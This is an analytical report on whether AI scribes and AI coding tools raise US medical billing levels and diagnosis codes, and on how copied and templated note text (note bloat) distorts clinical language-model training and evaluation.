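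One part of the analysis starts in 2021, which avoids most of this problem. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of visits by established patients billed at level 4 or 5 rose in every chapter of the diagnosis classification. For mental and behavioural disorders it rose from 63.1% to 72.6%, while for skin diseases it rose only from 39.7% to 41.8%. The largest increase, from 46.6% to 62.9%, was in a chapter that includes check-ups and screening. The rise continued after the rule change, but without a comparison group, it could have causes other than scribes.

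Trilliant thinks fraud is an unlikely explanation because unrelated systems would have had to conspire. But similar software and incentives could raise billing levels everywhere without a conspiracy. The company also argues that payers can settle the question by auditing the digital record that a scribe creates of each visit. They can do this only while the record exists, and the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps its audio and transcripts for 30 days.

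### The Peterson institute's reports

In early 2025, the Peterson Health Technology Institute's (PHTI) *Expert taskforce explores potential for AI-enabled technologies* called the financial impact of scribes unclear. By April 2026, PHTI listed as a main finding that providers' use of AI "is increasing billing intensity and inflating medical spending".

At the workshop behind the April report, insurers described an immediate rise in coding intensity when providers started using the tools, but according to the report, claims data lag too far behind to show the full effect. The report's main hospital example is a system where level 5 visits rose by 5% and level 4 visits by 7% among established patients, bringing in $1,004 more per provider per month. The example comes from a KLAS report on customers of Suki, a scribe vendor. The increase is about $12,000 per provider per year, roughly four times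 the UCSF estimate and six times the one from the five academic centres.

Caroline Pearson, PHTI's executive director, was more cautious than the report's headline. According to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, she said insurers and providers at the workshop agreed that coding intensity had risen, but there was not yet good data for 2025 to support this. PHTI's next report, in October, concluded that AI would probably make American health care more expensive and wasteful unless government and industry intervened (Owens, 2026, *AI's rocky road in health care*).

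PHTI's argument doesn't depend on anyone cheating. If scribes let doctors bill accurately for work they used to leave off the claim, spending rises while patients receive the same care. That is a sound reason for insurers to worry about prices, but researchers can't use it to judge whether the records became more accurate.

### Trials and national claims

A randomized trial would avoid the bias that arises when keen clinicians volunteer to use scribes, but the trials so far have concentrated on time and burnout. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a trial by Lukac and colleagues that compared two scribes with usual documentation. Both scribes improved some measures of burnout but continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies. Rotenstein and colleagues discuss the time results of two single-site trials.

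A study under way at the University of Minnesota, led by Nong and Neprash, is the most likely to settle the size of the coding effect. McDill (2026) describes the plan in *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence*. The team will use national Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes. It will count diagnoses per visit, calculate the share of visits billed at higher levels, and estimate how much of any rise in spending comes from extra visits and how much from coding. The university scheduled completion for December 2026, and the team has not yet published results.

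Reviewers cannot tell from claims alone whether the added codes were right. They would need to compare a sample of notes with recordings of the visits, without knowing which notes an AI scribe had drafted.

### How insurers responded

Insurers already rank AI-assisted coding among their top cost pressures for 2027, according to a PwC report described in Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026). Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare, warned in September that AI would "turbocharge" billing in the short term, but he thought the long-term savings would be worth it, according to Hughes (2026) in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*.

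The insurers' response is usually called downcoding, which means paying a claim at a lower level than the clinician billed. For example, Dai and colleagues describe the automatic cuts that Cigna began in October 2025. PHTI reports that other plans use algorithms to find doctors who bill high levels unusually often, compare them with peers who have similar patients, or pay less for certain billing modifiers. Some plans have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors and state regulators objected, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

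Downcoding can leave a claim that doesn't match the doctor's note. Suppose a doctor sees a patient about a cough, also adjusts the patient's diabetes drugs, and bills level 4, but the insurer pays for level 3. The note still describes two problems and a change of treatment, and the clinic's billing system still holds a level 4 charge. The insurer's files may hold the billed level, the paid level or both. If the clinic doesn't appeal, nobody has to reconcile these records.

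The same visit could therefore appear more complex in the clinic's data than in the insurer's. A drop in paid levels after October 2025 could reflect an insurer's new policy rather than a change in the visits themselves. A model trained to predict the level insurers paid would learn those policies as well as the medical features of the visits.

PHTI warns that broad payment cuts could hurt providers who never adopted AI tools, who are more often small, rural or independent. A doctor who types brief notes may do level 4 work without documenting enough to defend that billing level, while a colleague with an AI scribe may keep level 4 for an identical visit. Part of the difference between rural and urban patients in claims data would then come from whether their doctors use AI scribes.

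### Visit levels and diagnoses as training data

An inflated visit level harms most medical AI less than an inflated diagnosis does, because the level describes a single encounter rather than the patient. A level 4 visit could be about almost any illness, so knowing that someone had one is of little use to a developer training a model to recognize diabetes.

Diagnoses also last longer than the billing level, which affects only one claim if the doctor in the example sets it too high. If the scribe adds heart failure to the note and the doctor signs it, the diagnosis can pass to the problem list, then to later notes and the patient's risk score. A researcher selecting people with heart failure would include this patient years later.

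Billing levels affect models that forecast spending and coding AI that learns from past bills. They can also distort research that treats a high level as a sign of severe illness. A researcher who made that assumption would conclude that patients at the six Trilliant systems had become much sicker between 2018 and 2024.

The two kinds of code are connected, however, because a note that lists more problems can support a higher billing level. Added diagnoses could explain part of the 0.04 RVU increase at UCSF, and they would matter far more to a training set than the extra $1.30. Holmgren and colleagues did not count diagnoses, so their study cannot show whether this happened.

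## Evidence from hospital stays: more diagnoses without more treatment

Every hospital claim lists the patient's coded diagnoses, so insurers can search their inpatient claims for signs that AI is adding codes. Wennberg and colleagues published the most detailed study of this kind in March 2026, using claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They found that some hospitals had begun recording many more complications without giving much more treatment. In September the insurers' national federation, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, estimated that the trend had cost its companies $942 million.

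The rise in codes is well documented. AI's part in it is much less certain, and hospitals dispute that the added diagnoses are wrong.

### Complex stays and anaemia after childbirth

Wennberg and colleagues studied commercially insured patients admitted between April 2022 and March 2025. They included only types of stay that can be assigned to more than one DRG tier, and counted a stay as complex if it was assigned to a tier with a complication (CC) or major complication (MCC). They compared the 10% of hospitals where the share of complex stays grew most with all other hospitals.

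For maternity stays, they instead split the hospitals by whether the share of admissions with D62, the code for anaemia from acute blood loss, had grown by at least 30%. They also counted blood transfusions, which are easy to identify in claims.

| Hospitals | Measure | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest-growing tenth | Complex stays | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| All others | Complex stays | 51.2% | 55.4% |
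| D62 up by 30% or more | Maternity stays with D62 | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| D62 up by 30% or more | Maternity stays with a transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | Maternity stays with D62 | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| All others | Maternity stays with a transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At the hospitals where D62 grew fastest, staff recorded about 83 more anaemia diagnoses per 1,000 maternity stays at the end of the period than at the start, and gave about four more transfusions. The transfusion rate, which Wennberg and colleagues describe as flat, rose by about half, but from such a small base that the increase cannot account for the extra diagnoses. If severe bleeding had become three times as common, transfusions should have roughly tripled too.

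These hospitals also started from an unusually low rate. In 2022 they recorded D62 about half as often as the others, although they gave almost three-quarters as many transfusions, so they may have been missing cases. Catching up with the other hospitals would account for about half of the 8.3-point rise, and the rest took them well past that level.

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's companion article for general readers, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, includes a chart that shows a steeper rise at the fast-growing hospitals, from 3% to 15%. The article does not explain why its figures differ from the brief's.

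Sobel (2026), in a presentation for the Blue Cross plan in Tennessee, reported a similar pattern in that insurer's claims. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of maternity patients with the anaemia diagnosis rose from 4.6% to 7.1%, while the share of diagnosed women who received a transfusion fell from 8% to 6.5%. These percentages imply slightly more treatment, although a slide summarizes them as "More diagnoses, fewer treatments". Out of every 10,000 maternity patients, about 37 had both the diagnosis and a transfusion in 2021 (8% of 460), and about 46 did in 2025 (6.5% of 710). The transfusion rate among diagnosed women fell because most of the newly diagnosed women did not need blood.

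Sobel's second example was sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Diagnoses of sepsis with major complications rose by 7%, but treatment did not rise, and the average stay fell by 1.1 days. Adding milder cases to a group shortens its average stay, whether those cases are early sepsis that doctors used to miss or not sepsis at all.

### What the added codes cost

Wennberg and colleagues estimated the cost of the change by comparing actual spending in 2024–2025 with what the insurers would have spent if the mix of complex and simple stays had remained as it was in 2022–2023. For example, if a complex stay costs $12,000 and a simple one $8,000, and the complex share of 1,000 stays rises from 50% to 55%, the 50 extra complex stays cost $4,000 more each, or $200,000 in all.

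On this basis, the researchers attributed about a fifth (just under 2 percentage points) of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding. The method treats every additional complex stay as a result of coding, so if some patients really were sicker, the estimate also includes the cost of their illness.

D62 in maternity stays accounted for an estimated $22 million. The brief reports that sum for the whole study period, while the companion article reports it for a single year. The association's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, gave a national figure of about $2.3 billion, made up of $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending. The brief analyses only inpatient claims and gives no method for the outpatient figure, which is most of the total.

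### An audit of patients' charts

One Blue Cross plan checked both charts and claims at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers in the growth of complex coding. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of maternity admissions there coded D62 (acute blood loss anaemia) rose from 2.9% to 23.5%. Across all admissions, the share rose from 5.8% to 10.9%, compared with a rise from 4.5% to 5.1% at other hospitals in the same market. The plan reviewed maternity cases with its own obstetrician, and fewer than 20% met what a senior clinical executive called "established clinical criteria" for postpartum anaemia.

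If the audited charts were typical, fewer than 47 of the 235 codes recorded per 1,000 maternity admissions in 2024 would have met the criteria. In 2022, the hospital system had recorded only 29 per 1,000. If all 29 were valid, the system added about 206 codes per 1,000 admissions and captured fewer than 18 more real cases.

Wennberg and colleagues do not say how many charts the plan reviewed, how it selected them or what criteria it used. The plan also paid the bills. Without the criteria, nobody can tell how many of the rejected diagnoses were trivial and how many were unsupported or false. The result would be much stronger if the plan used a low haemoglobin threshold and a random sample of charts.

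The executive's statement does not mention AI, so the audit is evidence that many codes at one system were doubtful, but it does not identify the cause. The change matters to anyone who reuses the records, whatever caused it, because D62 at this system covered a much broader group of women in 2024 than in 2022.

### The September follow-up

The later analysis covered inpatient claims from 2023 to 2025. The $942 million is extra spending over 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023, according to the Reuters report *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026). Of this, $653 million, or about 70%, came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into better-paid categories. The association's companies cover more than 100 million people, so the total is less than $10 per member over two years.

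The association argued in its analysis that AI is well suited to finding these diagnoses because they "may be derived from single laboratory values" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). The woman whose haemoglobin fell from 12.0 to 9.5 fits this description. Software can search every chart for such a value in seconds, while a documentation specialist has to open the charts one at a time.

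Niasse also gives figures for patients who had major bowel surgery. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, diagnoses of partial blockage of the intestine rose by 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Excess acid shows up in a blood test, but a partial blockage usually requires a doctor to interpret scans and symptoms, so the larger increase fits the association's explanation less well. However, software can search scan reports as well as laboratory results, and a percentage increase means little without the starting rate. For example, a diagnosis that rises from 2.0% to 3.1% of patients has grown by 55%, though only 1.1% more of the patients have it.

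Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, said anaemia diagnoses after bowel surgery also rose, while transfusions did not. The association did not name hospitals or vendors, or show that any particular diagnosis was wrong.

### Did AI cause the rise?

Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals in their data used AI. They inferred that it played a role because the rise was fast, uneven and concentrated in certain diagnoses, and because it happened while hospitals were buying these tools. An appendix lists press releases and vendors' case studies, but the researchers did not match the hospitals in them to the growth figures.

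Some case studies support the idea that software adds billable diagnoses. SmarterDx, which sells software that reviews charts before the hospital sends its bill, credits its product with $5.3 million a year in new revenue at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences and $11.3 million at McLaren Health Care. The company has an incentive to report large numbers, and its figures don't show whether the diagnoses were correct. But insurers, whose interests are opposed to the vendor's, also say the software raises hospitals' income.

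The association's companion article offers slightly more direct evidence. Staff reviewed hospitals where the hospital or its vendor had publicly disclosed the use of AI. One facility's complexity rating rose by 6.7% after the facility announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at other facilities in the state. The association may have picked that facility because the increase was so large. A fair test would compare every hospital that announced AI use, including those whose coding did not change, with hospitals that had not yet started using it.

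AI use was also far more common than steep growth in coding. The companion article cites a 2023 survey in which 46% of hospitals and health systems used AI in billing, coding or claims. By the September analysis, the association put the share of hospital systems using AI coding tools above 60%. If having such a tool were enough to raise coding sharply, the steepest growth should have appeared in more than a tenth of hospitals. Certain products or settings might still have that effect, such as software that hospitals set up to search for missed complications.

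The timing only partly fits AI as the cause. At the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals, the complex share had already risen from 46.8% to 51.4% by the second quarter of 2023. More than a third of the total rise therefore happened during the period that Wennberg and colleagues treat as a baseline before significant AI adoption. At the other hospitals, the share rose only 0.8 points in the same year. Whatever set the first group apart in 2022, such as a new documentation programme, may have continued to do so later.

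Another difficulty is that the researchers selected hospitals because their complex share had grown. Such a group will include some whose share was, by chance, unusually low at the start and unusually high at the end. Some hospitals in the data had as few as 500 admissions over three years, or about 42 a quarter, so their complex share could easily be eight percentage points off its usual level in any one quarter.

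However, the group climbed fairly steadily, from 4.4 points below the other hospitals in the spring of 2022 to level with them in late 2023 and 4.4 points above them by early 2025. Luck cannot explain most of this pattern, because chance swings at the two ends would have appeared as sudden jumps, with the group close to the others in between. Something lasting changed at these hospitals. It could have been AI, but it could also have been a merger, a new surgical unit or a larger team of documentation specialists.

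Blue Health Intelligence, which carried out the March analysis, is a licensee of the association, so it shares the insurers' interest in the result. The interests of those involved matter most in how they describe the results. The brief disclaims any judgement on "clinical appropriateness or provider intent", but the association's press release links the spending to "aggressive, AI-enabled coding practices", and the companion article refers to upcoding.

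Its officials were more careful with reporters. Luke Chalker, a senior vice president, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI is "playing a role", according to Bot Mutiny. Hashmi conceded that "there may be an element of correct coding there", but she thought upcoding more likely because two similar hospitals with similar patients should not diverge (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). That is a good argument that hospitals' practices differ, but it does not show which hospital's codes are right or whether AI changed them.

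### The hospitals' reply: sicker patients

The American Hospital Association (AHA) attributes much of the rise to changes in the patients hospitals treat. Aaron Wesolowski, an AHA vice president, argued in March in Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* that simpler treatment is moving to clinics and doctors' offices, so the patients who still need a hospital bed are sicker on average. The AHA's August fact sheet adds that the population is ageing and chronic disease is becoming more common.

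A shift of simple cases to outpatient clinics could explain the slower growth at most hospitals. If 51.2% of a hospital's admissions are complex and 8 of every 100 admissions, all of them simple, move to outpatient clinics, the complex share rises to about 55.6% with no change in coding. That is almost exactly the level the slower-growing 90% of hospitals reached by 2025. Wennberg and colleagues did not measure how much care moved, so part or all of the 4.2-point increase at those hospitals may be unrelated to documentation.

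The same explanation works poorly for childbirth, because births did not move to outpatient clinics on a comparable scale. Anaemia codes also tripled at one group of maternity hospitals and barely changed at another. Women having babies may be getting older or less healthy, but that should have raised the rate at both groups, and transfusions should have risen more than they did.

The AHA's main statistic is also inconclusive. According to its fact sheet, the case-mix index, a common gauge of how ill hospital patients are, was about 5% higher in 2024 than in 2019. But the index is an average of DRG weights, and diagnosis codes affect which DRG a patient is assigned, so the index goes up if hospitals add more CCs to the same patients. Laboratory values, death rates or the share of patients who need intensive care would be better evidence that patients had become sicker.

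In response to the September analysis, an AHA spokesperson criticized insurers for relying on automated systems to downcode and deny claims. The criticism is fair, but it does not explain the anaemia figures.

### The coders' reply: reporting rules do not require treatment

Coding specialists object to using transfusion as a test. *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026) quotes Keisha Downes, who oversees coding and documentation at Beth Israel Lahey Health in Massachusetts, calling a transfusion "one possible intervention, not the diagnostic threshold." Her point rests on the coding guidelines, which also accept evaluation or monitoring as grounds for reporting a diagnosis. She also thought hospitals should ask why they had under-recorded complexity for so long.

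Cheryl Ericson, a nurse and documentation specialist at the consulting firm Brundage Group, explained the rules in more detail in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*. She rejected the association's statement that each secondary diagnosis lets a hospital charge more, because only about a quarter of the diagnosis codes count as a CC or MCC. She also noted that before considering a transfusion, doctors treat heavy bleeding after birth with fluids and with drugs that make the womb contract.

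Ericson and Downes are right that a patient can have anaemia and not need blood. A flat transfusion rate is good evidence that severe bleeding did not triple, but it doesn't show whether the added diagnoses were mild anaemia that doctors used to leave out or anaemia that patients never had. Ericson's examples have a similar weakness. Drugs that contract the womb treat bleeding rather than anaemia, and hospitals also give them routinely to prevent bleeding, so their use is little evidence of whether a particular woman was anaemic. A better test would use haemoglobin levels before and after birth and iron prescriptions.

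The dispute also arises because the standard for reporting a diagnosis differs from the standard for paying for it. A condition can be reported if it was only monitored, but Medicare's reviewers look for conditions that use substantially more hospital resources when they decide what belongs on the CC list. Ericson describes the benchmark as a condition that would lengthen the stay by at least a day in at least 75% of patients. A doctor can therefore correctly report mild anaemia that costs the hospital almost nothing, and the hospital receives a payment meant for patients who need more care.

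Ericson applies a stricter standard in her own work. She looks for monitoring or treatment beyond usual care, and would not ask a doctor about anaemia if the patient had only routine blood counts. She probably would not have asked about the woman in the example, who felt well and had one ordinary blood test the morning after giving birth, but a tool that searched for any large fall in haemoglobin would have generated a question. Ericson also conceded that some consulting firms had "pushed the boundaries" and that some hospitals may over-report the diagnosis.

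She suggested that safety campaigns had made doctors more alert to bleeding after birth, which might explain a gradual national rise in D62. That explanation is less convincing where use of the code rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years while the other hospitals in that market changed far less. Neither her article nor the AHA's fact sheet addresses the audit. The reporting rules could justify many of the rejected diagnoses if doctors had evaluated the women and the auditors required a transfusion to accept the diagnosis. If the auditors used an ordinary haemoglobin threshold, the rules would still allow a coder to record the doctor's diagnosis, but that would not make the diagnosis medically sound.

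Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many added diagnoses are legitimate conditions that hospitals had failed to capture, while others make no difference to the patient's care. He thought AI was accelerating existing billing incentives. His view seems to fit the evidence better than either side's account, although nobody has measured how many diagnoses fall into each group.

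### Coding growth before generative AI

Hospitals were recording more severe illness long before they had these tools. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* studied US hospital stays from 2012 to 2016 and found that the share with a major complication increased in 15 of the 20 groups of DRGs that accounted for the most payment. The researchers found no matching increase in patients' coexisting illnesses or risk-adjusted death rate. They linked the shift to at least $1.2 billion in additional payments.

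Federal investigators found the same trend in Medicare. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (2021) reports that the programme spent $109.8 billion on 8.7 million hospital stays in fiscal year 2019. Medical Economics' *Increase in more expensive hospital stay draws government scrutiny* reports that the number of stays at the highest severity level rose by almost 20% between 2014 and 2019, while the number at every other level fell. Stays at the highest level came to account for nearly half of Medicare's inpatient spending, even though they became shorter on average.

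The argument that followed was much like the one in 2026. The Inspector General recommended targeted reviews of hospital bills, but the agency that runs Medicare disagreed with the assessment and declined, according to the hospital finance managers' association (HFMA, 2021). The AHA objected that the investigators had not accounted for increasingly complex care.

The earlier rise of almost 20% in five years is nearly 4% a year. Between 2022 and 2025, the complex share grew by about 3% a year at the slower-growing 90% of hospitals and about 9% a year at the fastest-growing tenth. The measures differ, since the Inspector General counted Medicare stays at the highest severity level and Wennberg and colleagues calculated the share of commercial stays with any complication. Still, the comparison suggests that most hospitals continued at roughly the pace human coders had set and that only the fastest-growing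 tenth was unusual.

A group of hospitals selected for rapid growth will look exceptional in any period, so the growth at the fastest tenth may not be new. Blue Health Intelligence could check this by running the same analysis on claims from 2016 to 2019. If the fastest-growing tenth gained about 13 points in those years too, AI would not be needed to explain the later rise. If they gained only five or six, the case that something new happened after 2022 would be much stronger, and AI would be a leading candidate for the cause.

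## Note bloat and its effect on models that read notes

Payment rules influence both the length of a note and the diagnoses in it. Longer notes do not always contain more information, which matters to developers who train models on clinical text or build tools that read it.

Note bloat is the growth of notes through copied, templated or generated text that adds little new information. Length alone is a poor guide to it, because a three-page note from a first visit may be entirely new and a four-line note may only repeat yesterday's. An AI scribe that records a lung disease the doctor discussed but would have forgotten to write down makes the note longer and more complete. It adds bloat if it inserts a paragraph about an operation that five earlier notes already describe.

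### How payment rules made notes longer

From the mid-1990s until 2020, the billing level of a US office visit depended partly on how much history and examination the doctor wrote down. To bill level 4 for a new patient, for instance, a doctor had to document questions about at least ten organ systems. With a template, one click could insert "no fever, no chest pain, no joint pain" and a dozen similar phrases, regardless of why the patient had come.

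Medicare and the American Medical Association, which maintains the visit codes, removed these requirements in stages. In 2019 Medicare stopped asking doctors to re-enter history and examination findings already in an established patient's chart, provided they had reviewed and updated them. The 2021 rule change stopped counting history and examination toward the level of an office visit. In January 2023 the same change took effect for visits in hospitals, emergency departments, nursing homes and patients' homes. Doctors still record whatever history and examination the patient needs.

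The new rules removed one reason for padding notes, but others remain. Documenting one more problem can still support a higher billing level, and because insurers downcode claims, doctors have a reason to justify that level at length.

### Note length before AI scribes

In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.7 million notes from outpatient clinics at Oregon Health & Science University, written from 2009 to 2018. The median note grew from 401 words to 642 over that period. The researchers also compared each note with the last one the same author had written for that patient and counted the words that recurred in the same order. The median share of repeated words rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

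These medians imply that a typical note contained about 210 new words in 2009 and 265 in 2018, while the repeated words roughly doubled from 190 to 380. The calculation is rough because the redundancy figures come from a smaller set of notes. It suggests that about three-quarters of the growth was repetition and that doctors were also recording somewhat more than before.

By 2018 clinicians typed 29.4% of the text in their notes, copied 14.7%, and took the other 55.9% from templates. Rule and colleagues warn that a template can insert default examination findings that nobody observed. Such text is more harmful than clutter in training data, because a model learns from a normal examination that may never have taken place.

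Billing explains only part of note bloat. After adjustment for other factors, notes for level 4 visits were 27.9% longer than notes for level 3 visits, as expected under the old payment rules. But level 4 patients also tend to have more health problems, and their notes were slightly less repetitive. Residents and fellows, who generally do not bill for visits themselves, wrote notes 26.3% longer than those of other clinicians.

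Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, blame the design of the software for duplicate text in patient records. They examined all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. They counted text as duplicated if a run of ten words had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates, and almost half of those came from a different author's note.

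An EHR usually requires a new document for every visit and every author, so copying is the main way to keep an important fact where the next reader will see it. Without copying, information can end up spread across many short notes. The average telephone note held 42 new words, so a reader would have to open about a dozen of them to find 500. Steinkamp and colleagues therefore argue against simply banning copy and paste. A model that reads only the latest note would also lose information under a ban.

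The duplicated share of the text reportedly rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise probably comes from the method, because the collection begins in January 2015 and text copied from older notes would have looked new in the first year.

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, a study of 60,127 notes, found that residents' progress notes grew by 21% between 2017 and 2022, and the copied share rose from 42% to 56%. Notes by attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for the patients, grew by only 2%.

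### AI scribes can lengthen or shorten notes

Studies have found different effects of AI scribes on note length. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,881 emergency visits at Stanford in which the doctor used Microsoft's scribe with 8,463 in which the doctor did not. After adjustment for age, urgency and other differences, notes written with the scribe were 690 characters shorter (95% confidence interval 273 to 1,107), or about 6% of the average length of notes written without it.

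*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of early studies, found two clinic studies that reported note length, and notes were longer with a scribe in both. Dermatologists' notes were 30 to 50 words longer with a scribe than when they wrote by hand, although the doctors' own contribution fell by nearly half. In primary care, notes were 542 characters longer for 19 clinicians who used a scribe in more than 60% of their visits.

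The difference may depend on what the scribe replaces. Preiksaitis and colleagues suggest that emergency doctors may have relied less on templated text when they had a draft based on the conversation. A clinic doctor who used to type a few lines has little text to replace, so a full account of the visit makes the note longer. Selection may also have contributed at Stanford, where doctors chose at each visit whether to use the scribe. They used it more for younger, less urgent patients and for video consultations. The analysis adjusted for those factors but could not account for any preference for visits that doctors expected to be simple.

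The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which physicians contributed more text themselves when using Abridge's software than when working with a human scribe. This result concerns who wrote the text, so it cannot show that the notes were more repetitive.

Clinicians' edits also lengthen notes. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covered 248 visits and had no comparison group. The software's median draft was 168 words, and the median final note was 203. Doctors added 18,140 words in total and deleted 2,274, about 5% of what the software had written, so most of any padding in the drafts stayed in.

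Note length alone cannot show whether scribes reduce bloat. Preiksaitis and colleagues counted characters but did not assess note quality, and they acknowledge that shorter notes might be missing clinical detail. Comparing each note with the patient's previous one, as Rule did, would be more informative.

### One resolved diagnosis in ten daily notes

Suppose a man spends ten days in hospital. He arrives with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and receives fluids. Each morning his doctor copies the previous day's problem list into a new note and types a line below it about the day. On day 4 the doctor writes that his kidney function is back to normal, but nobody removes acute kidney injury from the list. On day 8 he develops pneumonia, and the doctor adds it to the list.

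| Statement | Days on which it appears | Mentions in the ten notes | Mentions if only the first copy stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury, giving fluids | 1 to 10 | 10 | 1 (day 1) |
| Kidney function back to normal | 4 | 1 | 1 (day 4) |
| Pneumonia, started antibiotics | 8 to 10 | 3 | 1 (day 8) |

The man's kidneys recovered six days before the last note, and pneumonia is the illness that needs treatment. But a model that counts mentions would rank kidney injury as his main problem, because it appears ten times in the notes and pneumonia appears three times. The hospital can still correctly bill for the kidney injury because staff treated it during the stay, so the repetition misleads only a reader who wants to know his condition on day 10.

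Giving a model less of the chart does not help. The notes from days 6 to 10 contain five copies of the kidney injury statement and no mention of the recovery. Removing the repeats leaves each of the three statements once, in the right order, so a reader can work out what happened.

Large language models do not simply count mentions, and a good one may pick up the line from day 4 if it is in the input. Older text-mining methods did rely on counts, so copied notes distorted their results. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* (2013) tested such methods on notes about patients with chronic kidney disease at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. One program tried to find medical terms by identifying pairs of words that occur together unusually often. When it was run on every note, 36% of the phrases it found came from three or fewer patients, compared with 6% when it was run on only each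 patient's last note. A nurse practitioner's name scored highly because one signed note had five copies.

More text did not make up for the repetition. A program that sorted words into topics did no better with 8,557 notes than with the 1,247 most recent ones. It did best with the 3,970 notes left after the researchers removed the most similar copies.

### Reading limits and leaked test answers

Repeated text also takes up some of the limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model can take in at once. Early clinical models had very small limits. *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes* points out that one hospital prediction model cut each note off at 512 tokens, while the median note in the seizure study had 1,019. The plan usually comes last in a note, so the cut could remove all of it.

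Input limits are now far larger, but whole charts can still exceed them, and a model may not use the text well even when it fits. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI-written summaries in a chart slightly worsened another model's output. It also cites earlier evidence that models are least reliable at retrieving material from the middle of a long input, which is where the day 4 recovery line falls in the example.

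Copying can also inflate a model's test scores. Developers train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another, unseen part. If they split the man's notes at random, his day 8 note might go into training and his almost identical day 9 note into the test. The model could then answer correctly by recalling the day 8 note, and its score would overstate how well it handles new patients.

Putting all of a patient's notes on the same side of the split between training and test data prevents most of this leakage, but some would remain because different patients' notes can share wording. In *Identifying and characterizing highly similar notes in big clinical note datasets* (2018), Gabriel, Kuo and colleagues searched 1.5 million notes from the University of California, San Diego, and found that 304,418 of them, about a fifth, closely resembled at least one other note. Of the 100 matched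 pairs they checked by hand, 14 were notes about different patients.

Shared templates can give models shortcuts linked to billing. If a hospital's template adds "acute blood loss anemia, will monitor" whenever a woman's haemoglobin falls sharply after childbirth, a model trained there could learn to recognize anaemia from that sentence instead of from the blood results. It would score well on other patients at the same hospital but miss anaemia in women elsewhere whose doctors write only the haemoglobin readings from before and after the birth.

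Duplication also occurs outside American records. Anetta and Horák (2025), in *Measuring Redundancy in Czech EHRs*, kept one record from each group of similar documents, and their collection shrank to 56.7% of its original size. With a looser definition of similarity it shrank to 8.3%, so such figures depend heavily on the threshold researchers choose.

### What happens when researchers remove the repeats

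Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022), in *"Note Bloat" impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, directly tested how note bloat affects predictions, using MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The models predicted death in hospital, remaining length of stay, readmission within 30 days and the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), according to the study's code page, *Deduplicate EHR notes for downstream tasks*.

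Removing duplicate text usually did little harm to the predictions and sometimes improved them significantly. When the researchers instead added copies of notes already in the record, some correct predictions became wrong, although the copies contained nothing new about the patient. Repetition alone can therefore change an answer, at least in the smaller neural networks of that period.

The largest recent test used modern language models and longer charts. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called TRACE, which was applied to about 5.3 million notes from two health systems. Epic's databases record which templates and earlier notes went into each new note, but not which words came from them, so TRACE compares the note with those sources to find matching passages of at least 50 characters. It deletes template text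 and keeps only the first copy of anything a clinician pasted. A second step catches long repeated passages that have no such records.

In a random sample of 1,000 Stanford patients, TRACE removed 47.3% of the text, or about 220,000 tokens per patient. Two physicians checked a sample of the deleted passages without knowing how TRACE had chosen them. They judged that clinicians had written between 0.3% and 6.6% of the deleted characters themselves, and they could not tell for another 7% to 16%.

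Cahoon and colleagues then compared models that used the original notes with models that used the shortened ones. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the event above one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

| Prediction | Text removed | Original notes | Shortened notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding after birth | 31% | 0.747 | 0.751 |
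| Readmission within 30 days, Stanford | 30% | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| Readmission within 30 days, MIMIC-III | 12% | 0.712 | 0.708 |

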